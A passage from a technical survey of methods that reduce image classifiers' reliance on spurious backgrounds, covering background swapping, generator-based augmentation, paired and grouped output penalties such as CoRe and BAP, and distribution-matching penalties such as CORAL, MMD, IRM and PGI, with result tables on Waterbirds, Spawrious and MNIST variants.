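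The comparison on the full set may also understate what Group DRO can do, since it reached 91.0% in Wang and Lu's experiments. Roder and Schweighofer used overall validation accuracy to decide when to stop training, to avoid using background labels at that stage. This rule may favour a network that does well on average over one that does well on its worst group. The rule is less likely to explain the collapse without the 240 images, because Group DRO then has no examples of the combinations it needs to learn.

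Changing images at random is not enough to stop a classifier from relying on backgrounds. Heavy augmentation gave similar validation accuracy to ordinary training, so Roder and Schweighofer rule out underfitting and suspect that it strengthened this reliance. This could happen when a piece of a waterbird image replaces part of a landbird image, because the label becomes partly "waterbird" even if the piece contains only lake. The classifier would then learn the correlation between lakes and waterbirds that the augmentation should remove.

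With a vision transformer instead of ResNet-50, removing the 240 images lowered worst-group accuracy from 90.8% to 89.8% for AutoBackSwap, from 78.5% to 45.5% for Chang and colleagues' method, and from 80.7% to 20.4% for Group DRO. The researchers did not retune any method for the transformer, so some might do better with different settings.

### Results on dogs and vehicles

The Waterbirds test images are made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, so a network trained on composites is tested on similar pictures. Spawrious is a useful check because an image generator produced each dog and its background together. In its one-to-one tests, 90% of each breed's training images show a scene particular to that breed, and the rest show a scene common to all breeds. In the many-to-many tests, two breeds share one pair of scenes, the other two share another pair, and the pairs are swapped at test time.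 The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Test | Ordinary training | Group DRO | CORAL | Chang and colleagues | AutoBackSwap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 89.1% | 91.9% | 91.3% | 93.3% | 88.9% |
| One-to-one, medium | 34.5% | 54.9% | 43.0% | 70.4% | 72.5% |
| One-to-one, hard | 71.7% | 80.1% | 71.0% | 74.9% | 81.4% |
| Many-to-many, easy | 81.1% | 77.6% | 81.4% | 89.5% | 92.6% |
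| Many-to-many, medium | 50.7% | 47.3% | 54.0% | 77.8% | 78.0% |
| Many-to-many, hard | 51.3% | 47.1% | 49.8% | 66.7% | 64.3% |

Group DRO beat ordinary training in all three one-to-one tests, where the common scene partly breaks the correlation, but did worse than it in all three many-to-many tests. AutoBackSwap was the best of the trained methods in four of the six tests. Its accuracy over all images ranged from 85.7% to 97.0%, but in the hardest many-to-many test it misclassified more than a third of the images in its worst group.

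Roder and Schweighofer also generated their own dataset, Spurious Vehicles, which follows the many-to-many design and shows four types of vehicle in four settings. Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of only 9.5%, Group DRO 4.8% and CORAL 4.7%, while AutoBackSwap reached 87.2%. The gap is large, but Roder and Schweighofer designed both the method and the test.

### Wrong masks and visible joins

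Replacing the detector's masks with full segmentations raised AutoBackSwap's worst-group accuracy on Spurious Vehicles from 87.2% to 90.1%. Better masks may therefore help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because the results come from three runs, with standard deviations of about two points.

In Roder and Schweighofer's tests on Waterbirds, masks that cut off parts of the bird reduced accuracy more than masks that included some background. They trained some detectors on masks that included every patch containing even one pixel of the bird. This kept a rim of old background around each bird, but accuracy fell only slightly. Accuracy fell sharply with masks that included only patches completely filled by the bird. Such masks cut off thin or small parts, such as legs and beaks, and leave them in the background that the generator works with. Coarser grids of 8 × 8 or 4 × 4 patches also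 lowered worst-group accuracy substantially.

Errors in inpainting matter much less. AOT-GAN gave the best results, but it beat simpler ways of filling the hole by only about 2 points in worst-group accuracy and 1 point in overall accuracy. Scrambled pixels, scrambled patches and the average colour of the image all worked nearly as well. Plain grey and random noise were the least effective. A poorly filled hole may reveal the outline of the bird that used to be there. This is a distraction, but it can't become a reliable shortcut because the removed bird's class is unrelated to the class of the bird now in the picture.

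The rim of original background around a pasted bird is a more serious possibility, because it moves with the bird. If most waterbirds are pasted with a few pixels of lake around them, those pixels still predict the label, even when the rest of the background is random. The small loss from generous masks suggests that this did little harm on Waterbirds. It could matter more for things with edges that are hard to separate from the scene, such as fur or branches.

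Pasted training images also look different from ordinary photographs. In *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, Sauer and Geiger (2021) reported results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-9's Mixed-Rand images, in which every object has a background from a random class. Its background gap was only 0.2 points, but its accuracy on the original photographs was 73.3%, compared with 95.6% for a network trained on ImageNet. A network can therefore have a very small background gap and still recognise objects poorly. The smaller training set probably accounts for part of the lost accuracy, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of pasting.

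### Recolouring the background of handwritten digits

Images with a plain background don't need a detector. The handwritten digits in MNIST, for example, are light strokes on black. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) recolours the background with a simple rule that replaces every pixel with a value of 12 or less, on a scale from 0 to 255, with a chosen mixture of red, green and blue. The paper writes such a rule as G(x, δ), where x is the image and δ is the new setting, here the colour.

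Training then aims to minimise the loss for the worst colour:

minimise over w: average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of loss(G(x, δ), y; w) ]

Here y is the label and w the network's weights. Finding the worst δ exactly is difficult, so the paper proposes three practical methods. The first trains on randomly chosen settings. The second tries several random settings and keeps those with the highest loss. The third repeatedly adjusts δ in the direction that increases the loss. All three can also include the loss on the unchanged images, with an adjustable weight.

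*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024), a later account of this work, reports that such training clearly outperformed ordinary training on several datasets, including MNIST, and for several kinds of change, including background colour. Recoloured MNIST digits should be close to the best case for augmentation, because the exact rule for changing the colour is known and leaves the digit almost untouched.

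Often no such rule exists, and one has to learn it from examples. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* trained a generator to turn blue backgrounds into red ones, using separate sets of blue and red MNIST images without matched pairs. The generator then supplied training images for five other collections. The classifiers were tested on red backgrounds:

| Collection | Ordinary training | Random settings | Worst of several random settings | Gradient search |
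|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 69.3% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 76.1% |
| Q-MNIST (digits) | 87.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| E-MNIST (letters and digits) | 63.5% | 85.9% | 86.1% | 84.1% |
| K-MNIST (Japanese characters) | 47.9% | 89.3% | 89.1% | 86.8% |
| USPS (digits) | 89.9% | 93.4% | 93.3% | 91.9% |

Choosing colours at random worked about as well as looking for difficult ones, and usually better than the gradient search. Training against tiny worst-case pixel changes, a standard defence against deliberate attacks, did worse than ordinary training on all five collections. As with heavy augmentation on Waterbirds, robustness to one kind of change did not bring robustness to another.

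The benefit of this training depends heavily on the quality of the generator. In one experiment, researchers trained classifiers on low-contrast photographs of house numbers and tested them on high-contrast ones. Ordinary training reached 55.9% accuracy, and training with a learned generator reached 74.3%. With a generator trained for only 10 steps, which produced random noise, the classifier did no better than with ordinary training. Accuracy rose as the generator improved.

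### Earlier work with image generators

Sauer and Geiger's Counterfactual Generative Network generates images using separate parts for an object's shape, its texture and the background. Each part receives its own class label, so the network can combine the shape of a mushroom, the texture of a barrel and the usual surroundings of a whale. To train a classifier to rely on shape, one labels each generated image with the class of its shape and chooses the texture and background classes at random.

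They first tested this on digits whose colours or textures nearly always matched the label in training but were random in the test:

| Test images | Ordinary training | With ordinary generated images added | With counterfactual images added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 35.9% | 40.7% | 95.1% |
| Coloured digits on coloured backgrounds | 10.3% | 10.8% | 89.0% |
| Textured digits on textured backgrounds | 10.1% | 10.4% | 85.7% |

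Adding ordinary generated images hardly helped, because an ordinary generator reproduces the correlations in the training data. The improvement came from choosing the attributes independently. Accuracy on digits whose colours still matched the label stayed between 97.4% and 99.7%.

Training on the counterfactual images lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy from 76.13% to 73.98%. On ImageNet-9, accuracy on the original photographs fell from 95.6% to 94.2%. The classifier became less dependent on the background, and the background gap shrank from 7.3 to 3.3 points. Most of that reduction came from losing the benefit of helpful scenes, as accuracy on same-class backgrounds fell from 86.2% to 83.4%, while accuracy on random-class backgrounds rose only from 78.9% to 80.1%.

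The generated pictures also had visible faults. For a small bird in the sky, the "texture" was mostly sky. Parts of an object, such as a dog's snout, sometimes remained in the background. The method assumes that each image divides neatly into one object and its surroundings, but crowded scenes and medical images often don't.

A gentler method reduced the background's influence without this loss on ordinary photographs. In *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning*, Mao, Cha and colleagues (2020) used BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet. Shifting BigGAN's internal values in certain directions changes the viewpoint or background in a similar way for every class. The researchers shifted the values by random amounts in these directions and added the resulting pictures to the training set with the same class labels. In a second version, they also transferred the appearance of the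 generated pictures to real photographs.

They tested the classifiers on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that shows household objects against unusual backgrounds and from unusual viewpoints. The table gives the results of the first version, with standard augmentation in all cases:

| Network and training images | ObjectNet | Ordinary ImageNet test |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet only | 20.48% | 68.82% |
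| ResNet-18, unsteered generated images added | 20.63% | 69.19% |
| ResNet-18, steered images added | 22.07% | 70.41% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet only | 30.00% | 78.57% |
| ResNet-152, unsteered generated images added | 33.17% | 78.53% |
| ResNet-152, steered images added | 34.47% | 79.46% |

For the larger network, most of the gain on ObjectNet also appeared with unsteered images. Some of that gain may have come from fine-tuning, since Mao and colleagues had trained both augmented networks for another 40 passes. Steering added about 1.3 to 1.4 points for either network. Ordinary accuracy rose slightly, perhaps because these pictures keep an object's natural shape and texture, while Sauer and Geiger deliberately combined parts from different classes.

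### Attributes that nobody changed

Randomising one attribute does not remove the correlations between other attributes and the label. Suppose floor colour and wall colour each agree with the shape in 95% of training images, and an engineer randomises only the floor colour. A network that uses only wall colour can still reach a loss of 0.199, so the network may switch from relying on floor colour to relying on wall colour. A test that changes only the floor colour would then show excellent robustness, even though the network would still fail when the wall colour changed.

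AutoBackSwap has the same limitation with anything that belongs to the cut-out object. A bird photographed over a lake may have a bluish tint from the water, which remains when the program pastes the bird into a forest. Roder and Schweighofer warn that their method does not address misleading cues in the foreground, and that robustness to background changes should not be taken as robustness to other changes. Steering a generator can change attributes that nobody has named, but only those the generator has learned to vary. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that some correlations will remain.

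Even when an attribute is randomised in training, a network can make errors on values outside the training range. In the 3D Shapes experiment by Yang and colleagues, the training colours were random, but the ordinary network still failed on about half the images in new hues.

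## Penalising output change within matched pairs

Training on changed images leaves small sensitivities in place because the loss compares each output with the label but never with the output for the other version of the picture. A paired penalty adds the missing comparison:

minimise over w: average of loss(f(x), y) + λ × average of D(f(x), f(x′))

Here x and x′ are the two images of a matched pair, y is their label, f is the network with weights w, and D is a distance between two outputs. The penalty strength λ sets the trade-off between low classification loss and close agreement between the outputs, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. Some versions also apply the classification loss to x′, which combines the penalty with data augmentation.

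The penalty can't replace the classification loss, because a network that gives every image the same output has a penalty of zero.

### What to compare

One option is to compare the scores that go into the softmax, which are also known as logits. The squared logit difference adds up the squared changes over all classes:

squared logit difference = Σ [s(k) − s′(k)]²

Other penalties compare the probabilities. The most common are the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and a symmetric relative of it, the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence:

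KL(p, p′) = Σ p(k) × log[p(k) / p′(k)]

JS(p, p′) = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(p′, m), with m = (p + p′)/2

The gull's "waterbird" score fell from 2 to 0.5 on a new background, while its "landbird" score stayed at 0. The table compares this gull with one that the network recognises much more confidently, but whose "waterbird" score falls by the same amount.

| Waterbird score | Probability of "waterbird" | Squared logit difference | KL | JS |
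|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 → 0.5 | 0.88 → 0.62 | 2.25 | 0.168 | 0.046 |
| 8 → 6.5 | 0.9997 → 0.9985 | 2.25 | 0.0007 | 0.0002 |

The squared logit difference is the same for both gulls, but the KL divergence is about 250 times smaller for the one classified confidently. A KL penalty therefore does little to reduce the remaining sensitivity in clear pictures. The squared logit difference still penalises it, which helps if the network will later have to classify blurred pictures.

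With the squared logit difference, adding 1.5 to both scores for one image in a pair incurs a penalty of 4.5, even though the probabilities don't change. A network can also lower the penalty by shrinking all its scores, which makes it less confident without reducing the background's influence relative to the bird's.

KL depends on the order of the images. For the first gull it is 0.168 in one direction and 0.219 in the other. JS is the same in both directions and never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, so a single faulty pair can't dominate training. This is useful with generated images, where an edit may have changed the correct label.

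A stricter approach is to compare internal representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes before its final scores. If two images have identical representations, any classifier built on top gives them the same output. Requiring only equal outputs is weaker, because the representation may still encode the background while the last layer ignores it. Requiring identical representations also removes information that another task might need.

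### A worked example

A classifier with only two inputs shows how the penalty moves a decision from a shortcut to the relevant attribute. Let the label y, the shape s and the wall colour c each be +1 or −1. Shape agrees with the label 90% of the time and wall colour 95% of the time, independently of each other given the label. The classifier computes the score

f = w_s × s + w_c × c

and its answer is the sign of f. The classification loss is the squared error (y − f)².

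The average of s × y is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the average of c × y is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Because the two attributes are independent given the label, the average of s × c is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Changing the wall from +1 to −1 changes the score by 2w_c, which gives a squared penalty of 4w_c². The whole objective is therefore

1 + w_s² + w_c² − 1.6w_s − 1.8w_c + 1.44w_s w_c + 4λw_c²

Setting its derivatives to zero gives

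w_c = 0.324 / (0.4816 + 4λ)

w_s = 0.8 − 0.72w_c

| λ | Shape weight | Wall weight | Change in score when the wall changes | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 1.35 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 100% |
| 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0% |

When shape and wall disagree, the larger weight determines the answer. The shape weight overtakes the wall weight near λ = 0.054, and the classifier switches from always following the wall to always following the shape, which lowers its accuracy on data like the training set from 95% to 90%. The flip rate drops from 100% to zero, although the score's sensitivity to the wall has barely changed. Only a much stronger penalty removes most of that sensitivity.

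The value 0.054 applies only to this example. It depends on the two agreement rates, the classification loss and the distance in the penalty, so engineers have to choose λ separately for each problem.

### Holding one output fixed

The squared penalty pulls both outputs in a pair towards their midpoint. For the gull with waterbird scores of 2 and 0.5, it lowers the score on the original picture and raises the score on the changed one. To prevent this, a training program can treat f(x) as a constant when it works out how the penalty should change the weights, which is called stopping the gradient. The penalty then pulls only the output for x′ towards the output for x. The original score can still move, because both images pass through the same weights and the program recomputes f(x) at every step.

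Stopping the gradient also changes the result of training. In the wall-and-shape example with λ = 1, the weights settle at 0.87 for shape and 0.09 for the wall, instead of 0.75 and 0.07. This happens because relying more on shape helps bring the changed image's score back to the fixed target. In the ordinary penalty, shape contributes equally to both scores, so its contribution cancels out.

This one-sided version makes sense when x is a photograph and x′ is a generated copy with visible faults. There is less reason to prefer it for two 3D Shapes images that differ only in floor colour, since neither is more reliable.

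### Grouping images of the same object

Matched pairs are often unavailable, but many collections contain several photographs of the same person or object. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, use such photographs in a method called conditional variance regularisation, or CoRe. They put images in the same group if they share both a class and an identity, such as all photographs of one person wearing glasses. The penalty is the variance of the network's output within each group, averaged over the groups:

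penalty = (1/m) × Σ over groups [average of (f(x) − group mean)²]

Here m is the number of groups. An image with no partner forms a group of its own and adds nothing to the sum. For a group of two, the variance is a quarter of the squared difference between the outputs, so CoRe includes the paired penalty as a special case.

The method doesn't require naming the irrelevant attribute. If two photographs of the same person differ in lighting, background and pose, the penalty discourages the network from responding to any of them. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen call attributes that can change in this way style features, and those that stay fixed for a given object core features. The division depends on the task. They ask, for example, whether grey is part of what makes an animal an elephant or just a colour that could change.

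Their first theorem concerns arbitrarily large changes to the style features. It assumes that the classifier is a two-class logistic regression, which computes one weighted sum of the pixels, and that the style features affect the pixels linearly. Ordinary training then almost surely leaves some weight on a style feature. A large enough change in that feature can push the score arbitrarily far in the wrong direction, so the worst-case loss is infinite. With an infinitely strong penalty, CoRe's worst-case loss approaches the best possible value as the training set grows.

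In the proof, an infinite penalty forces all images in a group to have the same score, so the classifier can't put weight on any difference between them. If these differences cover every direction in which style can vary, the classifier can't put any weight on style. The theorem therefore requires enough grouped images to cover all of those directions.

The second theorem deals with small changes and gives a rule for choosing λ:

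worst-case loss ≈ training loss + √ξ × average within-group standard deviation of the loss

Here ξ limits the average squared size of the change, measured relative to how much the style features already vary within a group. The best penalty strength is λ = √ξ. For changes of half a standard deviation, for example, the best λ is 0.5. The approximation holds only when both the change and the existing variation are small. It also applies to a penalty on the loss, whereas most of the experiments penalise the logits. Neither theorem covers a deep network facing a large change, so only experiments support using CoRe in that case.

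### Experiments with CoRe

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen trained small convolutional networks on data in which an irrelevant attribute was correlated with the label, then reversed the correlation at test time. The table gives error rates without and with the penalty, averaged over five runs.

| Task (irrelevant attribute) | Grouped images | Error, correlation as in training | Error, correlation reversed |
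|---|---|---|---|
| Man or woman (glasses) | 500 of 16,982 | 2.0% → 5.9% | 38.5% → 24.1% |
| Glasses or no glasses (image quality) | 5,000 of 20,000 | 2% → 13% | 65% → 28% |
| Adult or child stick figure (movement) | 50 of 20,000 | 3% → 4% | 41% → 9% |
| Horse or elephant (colour) | 250 of 1,850 | 24% → 30% | 52% → 30% |

The stick figures gave the best result with the fewest groups. Adults are taller than children in these drawings, and in the training data children also move more. Fifty pairs showing the same figure in slightly different movements removed most of the dependence on movement. This is close to an ideal case, because height is easy to see and the two images in each pair differ in little besides movement.

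Penalising the variance among all images of a class, or among all images in the dataset, did not reduce errors on the reversed test for men and women. A penalty on all variation suppresses useful differences between people as much as the effect of glasses. The 24.1% error in the table comes from groups with equal numbers of men and women. With only men in the groups, the error was 35.7%, compared with 49.4% for ordinary training on the same data.

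Photographs of one person differ in many ways, so they make poor matched pairs, but they are sometimes useful for training. In another experiment, the team trained networks to detect glasses using about 290 photographs of ten people, without deliberately correlating anything else with the label. The penalty reduced the error on photographs of other people by 2 to 7 points in all five such datasets. With so few people, accidental details such as a dark background can easily match the label, and penalising differences in output between photographs of the same person discourages the network from using them.

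### The penalty compared with augmentation

When only a few images have changed copies, a penalty can reduce reliance on the irrelevant attribute more than augmentation does. Suppose 2% of the training images in the wall-and-shape example have a copy with the opposite wall colour. Adding these copies to the training data and minimising the ordinary loss gives weights of 0.39 for shape and 0.60 for the wall, so wall colour still determines the prediction. Penalising the differences within the same pairs, with λ = 1 and the penalty averaged over the pairs alone, gives weights of 0.75 for shape and 0.07 for the wall.

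Augmentation works by changing how often the wall agrees with the label, which a few copies barely affect. The penalty compares outputs within pairs, so even a few pairs are enough to show that the output changes with the wall. With enough copies, the penalty's advantage disappears in this example. Once about 6% of the images have copies, augmentation alone gives shape a larger weight than the wall, and if every image has one, the wall's weight falls to zero.

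The penalty can work even if the copies don't break the correlation. In the image-quality experiment, photographs of people with glasses usually had lower quality than the others. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen took 5,000 photographs of people with glasses and paired each with a copy at a different quality, drawn from the same low range. Without the penalty, adding the copies left the error on the reversed test almost unchanged, at about 65%, because low quality was still correlated with glasses. With the penalty, the error was 13%.

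That comparison puts augmentation at a disadvantage. An engineer who knew that image quality was the problem would degrade photographs from both classes at random, which would remove the correlation without any penalty. The elephant experiment has a similar weakness. All 250 added pictures were greyscale elephants, so adding them to the training set only strengthens the link between grey and "elephant".

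The team also tested the penalty on rotated handwritten digits and reports that, with it, the network needed fewer changed images to reach a given error. The network with the penalty had an error of 10% on rotated test digits. The team reports 22% accuracy for the network without it, but the surrounding text suggests that this may be a 22% error rate, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

### Stable outputs on partly revealed images

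The CoRe experiments mainly target shortcuts, whereas You's floor-colour experiment on 3D Shapes applied a paired objective to leftover sensitivity. The training of the shape classifiers had three variants:

| Variant | Training |
|---|---|
| Neutral | The ordinary shape task on complete images |
| Robust | The shape task, plus encouragement to keep the output stable when the floor changes in a partly revealed image |
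| Fragile | The shape task, plus encouragement to react to the floor in a partly revealed image |

Each variant used two architectures, ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, and three random starting points, for 18 models in total. The paper describes the robust and fragile objectives in words, without a formula for the distance or a value for λ.

DECAF's fragility score was lowest for the robust models, higher for the neutral ones and highest for the fragile ones. It also closely tracked how often predictions changed under floor-colour changes kept out of training. The order of the variants stayed the same under other kinds of noise, including independent noise on each pixel. The objective can therefore reduce sensitivity that ordinary training leaves in place, and the reduction isn't limited to one pattern of noise.

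However, the neutral models were trained only on complete images, so some of the robust models' advantage may come from training on noisy, partly revealed images rather than from the comparison within pairs. A fourth variant, trained on such images with the ordinary loss, would separate the two effects. The robust and fragile models were both trained on these images, so the difference between them shows that the direction of the objective matters.

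The experiment also provides little evidence about whether this stability reduces accuracy, because the intended comparison included only models that remained accurate on complete images and whose final answers hardly depended on the floor.

### Matching an anchor instead of a second image

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, May 2026) includes the kind of control that the floor-colour experiment lacks. Its method, Background-invariant Anchor Pre-training (BAP), modifies the image encoders of two vision-language models, CLIP and SigLIP 2. BAP compares each changed image with a fixed target, called an anchor, instead of with a second image.

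To make an anchor, a program pastes one cut-out object onto several random backgrounds. A frozen copy of the encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the program averages these lists and scales the result to length one. The method then trains another copy of the encoder on the same object against new random backgrounds, with the loss

loss = 1 − cosine(f(x′), a)

Here f(x′) is the representation of the new picture and a is the anchor. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. Using an anchor is similar to stopping the gradient, except that the target stays fixed throughout training. Because the anchors are fixed and differ between objects, they also prevent the encoder from giving every picture the same representation, so the method needs no class labels at this stage.

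The averaging relies on these encoders representing a scene approximately as the sum of a part for the object and a part for the background. Averaging over many backgrounds then leaves the object's part plus a constant that is the same for every object. On pasted scenes, the cosine between the scene's representation and the sum of its parts was 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP, compared with 0.66 to 0.75 for encoders trained in other ways. These figures may overstate how well the sum approximates the scene, because representations of natural images tend to point in similar directions anyway.

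After this training, Zaazou and Thomas froze the encoder and trained a simple classifier on Waterbirds, either with the usual 95% agreement between bird and background or with 100%, which leaves no correlation-breaking examples. The control used exactly the same pasted images and the same amount of computation, but trained the encoder to predict the class labels with the ordinary loss. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

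| Encoder | CLIP, 95% | CLIP, 100% | SigLIP 2, 95% | SigLIP 2, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.6% | 24.5% | 67.4% | 21.9% |
| Control: same images, ordinary loss | 82.7% | 71.4% | 88.3% | 76.8% |
| BAP | 92.1% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 92.7% |

The control accounts for most of the improvement over the original encoder, but BAP adds another 16 to 20 points when the correlation is perfect. The benefit varies considerably with the starting weights. Across four versions of CLIP trained on different data, the control's worst-group accuracy ranged from 63.6% to 87.4%, while BAP's stayed between 91.1% and 92.2%. With OpenAI's weights, the gap between them was less than 4 points. On a gender-classification task with 95% correlation, the control slightly outperformed BAP for SigLIP 2, at 76.2% against 75.8%.

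High worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds doesn't require a paired penalty. Roder and Schweighofer's AutoBackSwap reached 92.2% without correlation-breaking examples, using the ordinary loss and a ResNet-50. The two results come from different networks and training images, so they don't show which method is better, but they suggest that careful augmentation can close much of the gap in the table.

Zaazou and Thomas also varied the anchors. Worst-group accuracy was 92.1% with 16 backgrounds per anchor and 87.1% with one, so averaging out the background contributes a modest part of the result. In a more extreme test, they replaced the anchors with two random directions, one for all waterbirds and one for all landbirds. Worst-group accuracy remained 90.2% on Waterbirds but was 11.7% and 7.1% on two pairs of bird species in real photographs. Average accuracy on those pairs was 23.1% and 14.7%,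 well below the 50% expected from guessing, so something besides lost information may have gone wrong. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge such a method by Waterbirds alone, since its birds and backgrounds come from the same collections as the pasted training images.

With the proper anchors, BAP improved worst-group accuracy on the real photographs by more than 10 points over the original encoders. With only 50 cut-out birds, each pasted onto at least 16 backgrounds, worst-group accuracy was within about 3 points of the result with roughly 5,000 birds. For CLIP at 100% correlation, it was 91.6% when the birds were cut out with accurate outlines, 89.9% with outlines that were too wide, 90.5% with outlines that cut into the bird, and 82.5% with plain rectangles. A rectangle includes part of the original scene, which is pasted onto each background along with the bird, so the loss doesn't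 train the encoder to ignore it.

Matching representations removed the influence of backgrounds on bird classification, but it also removed much of the encoder's ability to recognise scenes. In a test of scene recognition, the original CLIP encoder recognised 93% of classrooms and 92% of canyons. After BAP training on birds, it recognised 0% and 1%. Recognition of igloos fell least, from 93% to 81%. Zaazou and Thomas consider this loss acceptable for a specialised classifier, but it makes the encoder unsuitable for tasks where the scene matters. A penalty on the final outputs would not necessarily have this effect, because it lets the network keep information about the scene in its internal layers.

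### Attributes that the pairs leave unchanged

Like augmentation, a paired penalty can move a network from one shortcut to another, because it acts only on differences that appear within the pairs. Suppose the wall-and-shape example also has a floor colour that agrees with the label 95% of the time, independently of the other attributes given the label. Ordinary training then gives weights of 0.20 for shape and 0.42 each for wall and floor. A very strong penalty on wall changes reduces the wall's weight to zero, but raises the weight for shape to 0.32 and for the floor to 0.67. The original example began with the same weights, with the wall in place of the floor.

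In one test, BAP helped with kinds of object that were missing from its training images. Zaazou and Thomas used BAP to train an encoder on pasted vehicles, leaving out trucks and motorbikes. They then trained classifiers on real photographs in which, for example, every car was on grass and every truck was on water. Worst-group accuracy for cars and trucks was 30 points higher than with the original CLIP encoder. The encoder had therefore learned to ignore backgrounds for vehicles in general, although CLIP's earlier training had probably included many trucks. Only the background changed at test time, so the result doesn't show whether the encoder would also ignore an unusual paint colour.

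Groups of ordinary photographs offer some protection against attributes that nobody has identified, because many things vary between the photographs at once. However, they give less precise control. In the image-quality experiment, CoRe's error on the reversed test was 28% when the groups contained different photographs of the same person and 13% when they contained copies that differed only in quality.

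## Penalising dependence on an attribute without matched pairs

Waterbirds has no matched pairs, so a paired penalty can't work on it, but the background labels still let us compare groups of pictures. If a network ignores the background, its outputs for waterbirds on land should have about the same distribution as its outputs for waterbirds on water. Penalising differences between groups requires much less information than penalising differences within pairs, but it guarantees less, because two groups can match on average while individual predictions still depend on the background.

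### What each method equalises

Several methods compare a network's internal representations, also called features. CORAL calculates how much each feature varies, and how closely each pair of features varies together, separately for each background. These numbers form a covariance matrix C, and the penalty is the difference between the two matrices:

CORAL penalty = Σ over pairs of features (i, j) of [C_water(i, j) − C_land(i, j)]²

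The background can still be easy to predict from the features when their covariances are equal. A feature that averages 0 on land and 10 on water, with the same small spread on both, predicts the background perfectly but adds nothing to this penalty.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) doesn't have this gap. It uses a similarity function that is 1 for identical sets of features and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

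MMD² = average similarity within water + average similarity within land − 2 × average similarity between water and land

With a suitable similarity function, such as a bell curve, this is zero only when the features have the same distribution on both backgrounds.

Adversarial training replaces the fixed formula with a second network, which tries to predict the background from the features. The main network's objective is

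minimise: classification loss − λ × loss of the background predictor

while the second network tries to lower its own loss. If it ends up guessing, the features contain nothing about the background that it can use, although a larger predictor might still find something.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) compares environments, which are parts of the training data where the attribute agrees with the label to different degrees. It requires the features a model uses to give the same label probabilities in every environment. In a common test with coloured digits, colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. The digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both, because the researchers deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the images. Shape therefore meets the requirement and colour doesn't, even though colour predicts the label better in both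 environments. If colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in both, it would meet the requirement too.

Group DRO adds no penalty to its worst-group loss:

minimise over w: max over groups g of [average loss in g]

This often brings the groups' losses closer together, but it never compares their outputs.

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, sort most of these methods by the statistical condition they aim for:

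| Condition | Meaning for Waterbirds | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Features independent of the attribute | Same distribution of features on land and water | CORAL, MMD, adversarial training |
| Features independent of the attribute, given the label | Same distribution on land and water within each kind of bird | Conditional versions of MMD and adversarial training |
| Label independent of the environment, given the features | Same features imply the same label probabilities in every environment | IRM |

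### Matching average predictions

Ahmed, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic generalisation with group invariant predictions*, proposed a simpler comparison, predictive group invariance (PGI). For each class, it averages the predicted probabilities over the images that follow the shortcut and over those that don't, then penalises the difference:

loss + λ × Σ over classes c of KL(q(c), p(c))

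Here p(c) is the average prediction for images of class c that follow the shortcut, and q(c) is the average for the other images of that class. The last layer's weights are constants in the penalty, so training can lower it only by changing the features.

PGI can work without attribute labels. The team trained a network normally for one pass, then used an existing method to infer which images followed the shortcut the network had begun to learn. This method correctly grouped 97% of coloured digits, 98% of objects on plain colours and 80% of objects on photographed scenes. The table gives accuracy when each object appears in a colour or scene that usually accompanies another class.

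| Method | Coloured digits | Objects on plain colours | Objects on scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.7% | 1.1% | 29.2% |
| IRM | 55.2% | 2.1% | 28.8% |
| Group DRO | 79.2% | 43.2% | 31.8% |
| Conditional MMD | 97.9% | 27.4% | 35.9% |
| PGI | 98.5% | 51.6% | 36.3% |

PGI outperforms conditional MMD by a large margin only for objects on plain colours. On scenes, its accuracy rose to 42.7% when the researchers supplied the true groups, so part of its weakness there came from inferring the groups wrongly.

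These figures also depend on the team having chosen λ and the other settings using validation images that included swapped colours and scenes. When they used only ordinary validation images, PGI's accuracy on the digits dropped from 98.5% to 58.2%. That is still better than ordinary training, but an engineer who has no images with swapped colours or scenes should expect a much smaller benefit than the table shows.

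### Comparing all images or only images of the same class

A penalty that compares predictions on all water images with predictions on all land images would count against even a perfect classifier. In the Waterbirds training set, 85.2% of the water images show waterbirds but only 1.6% of the land images do, so a perfect classifier would answer "waterbird" at those rates. If the penalty were strong enough to make the rates equal, the most accurate classifier possible would call nearly every waterbird on water a landbird. It would be right on 78.4% of the training set, only slightly better than the 76.8% from calling every bird a landbird.

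Comparing waterbirds only with waterbirds, and landbirds only with landbirds, avoids the problem. But this is not always the right choice, as Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) show in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. They define a classifier f as counterfactually invariant if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′ of the attribute

where X(z) is the input as it would have been with the attribute set to z and everything else unchanged. This is invariance to an intervention, as with a repainted floor. Without matched pairs nobody can check it directly, so Veitch and colleagues worked out which statistical condition such a classifier must meet in ordinary data. The answer depends on what causes what.

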